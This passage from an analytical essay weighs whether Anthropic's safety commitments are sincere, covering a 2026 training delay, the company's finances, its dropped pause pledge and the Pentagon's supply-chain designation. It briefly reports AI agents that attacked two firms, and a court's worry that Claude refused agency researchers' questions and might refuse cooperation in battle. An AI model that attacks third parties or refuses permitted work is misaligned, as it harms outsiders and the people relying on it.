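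Anthropic's own strategy has the same problem. Amodei writes that many people joined the company because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then usually become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar can happen with customers and the media. If he is right, the benefits of responsible behaviour at least partly make up for its burdens. That would be good for safety, since even cynical companies would then behave well, but it would also make good behaviour weaker evidence of sincerity.

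### Whether slowing down saves money

A delay that reduces a company's bills isn't a sacrifice. Three days after Amodei's September essay, Wimbish and Dayen suggested in the American Prospect that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic were spending investors' money. Frontier developers pay for each model before they know what it will earn, and slower development would let them earn more from one model before paying for the next.

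This is unlikely to explain Anthropic's own delay, given the accounts it published the following month. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised about $141 billion by the end of June and still had $131 billion. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. It then sold shares for tens of billions more, so it was not about to run out of money.

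Most of Anthropic's future spending is also hard to reduce. A Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes puts its cloud-computing contracts at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, or $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks, whether or not the company trains anything. The delay would be extremely expensive if the computers stood idle, but if Anthropic used them to serve paying customers, the revenue could offset part of the cost.

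The Prospect's theory works better for an industry-wide slowdown, which Amodei wanted in September. Each company could then put off signing its next contracts without losing customers to the others. The theory may also fit OpenAI better than Anthropic, though OpenAI has published much less about its finances. Altman's decision not to list the company in 2026 doesn't fit the theory easily, because a business short of money would normally want to sell shares sooner. But a company whose agents had just attacked two other firms might have expected a poor price.

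### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models require. In earlier versions, the company had pledged to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. It dropped that pledge in the new version and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A pledge of this kind is a company's attempt to limit its own future choices, and it is informative only if breaking it would hurt the company. Anthropic's critics were angry, but nine months later the company completed the largest share sale in history. Companies that make such pledges in future will find it harder to persuade anyone that breaking them would hurt. OpenAI's promises have a similar weakness. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 the company changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements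 if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

When Anthropic made the pledge in 2023, no model was close to triggering it, so it could have reassured staff and regulators while requiring little of the company. Anthropic dropped the pledge when keeping it might have meant stopping development. A sincere company might have done the same if it thought that stopping alone would let somebody less careful build the most powerful AI first, but Anthropic already believed something like this when it made the pledge.

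Since then Anthropic has mostly said that a slowdown must include everyone. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its share prospectus, the company would admit embedded evaluators unilaterally, but the rest of Amodei's plan had to apply across the industry. The November delay went further than Anthropic had told investors to expect, which makes it better evidence of sincerity than a promise would be. Anthropic also adopted a waiting period with the delay, but it is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try 14 days. It might have chosen a short period because it sincerely wants to slow down but fears falling behind, or because it wants credit for restraint while giving up little.

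All that remains of the old pledge is a sentence in Amodei's November essay, which says that if Anthropic ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. The February version of the policy shows that such a promise can be weakened when circumstances change.

### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic's defenders can point to a penalty that the company would not have wanted as publicity. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Talks over how the military could use Claude broke down in February 2026. AEI, a Washington think tank, says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. On March 3 Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which meant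 that contractors might have to stop using Claude in their work for the military.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she found that one designation was invalid under the statute and also unconstitutional, because the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. In its own records, the Pentagon had complained of the company's "hostile manner through the press". Its officials also kept negotiating for Claude after declaring it a danger, which the judge thought was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

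A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order and that its advocacy on AI safety had played no part, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. On this evidence, the court thought it reasonable to worry that the model might refuse to cooperate during a battle. It did not find that Anthropic meant any harm, and the dissenting judge thought the law required such a finding. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

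The two courts disagree about whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for what it said or for what it refused to sign, but neither attributes the punishment to a warning about extinction. The public statements that annoyed officials were about the contract dispute and the limits Anthropic wanted on military use. The designation is therefore poor evidence of how much the company's catastrophic-risk warnings have hurt it. It does show that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes lose business over a principle, which makes it somewhat more likely that they mean other things they say.

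The companies probably didn't expect to lose so much. Anthropic could foresee losing a $200 million contract, which was worth a little over two days' revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. It had less reason to expect the government to treat it as a threat. The damage also seems to have been limited. The California court blocked the broader designation, and the surviving one applies only to contractors' work on Pentagon contracts. When the appeals court refused to suspend the order in April, it referred to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

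The export order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 is more closely connected to the company's warnings, because officials had been hearing for two months how dangerous Mythos was. But Anthropic hadn't chosen that penalty either, and an unexpected penalty is weak evidence of what a company was willing to accept. Its later conduct is better evidence, because it continued to warn after June, when it knew what might happen, and told investors in its prospectus that its views on safety could bring more retaliation. By the time of Amodei's November essay, though, the Democrats had won both houses of Congress and most voters wanted AI to slow down, so warning had probably become less politically risky.
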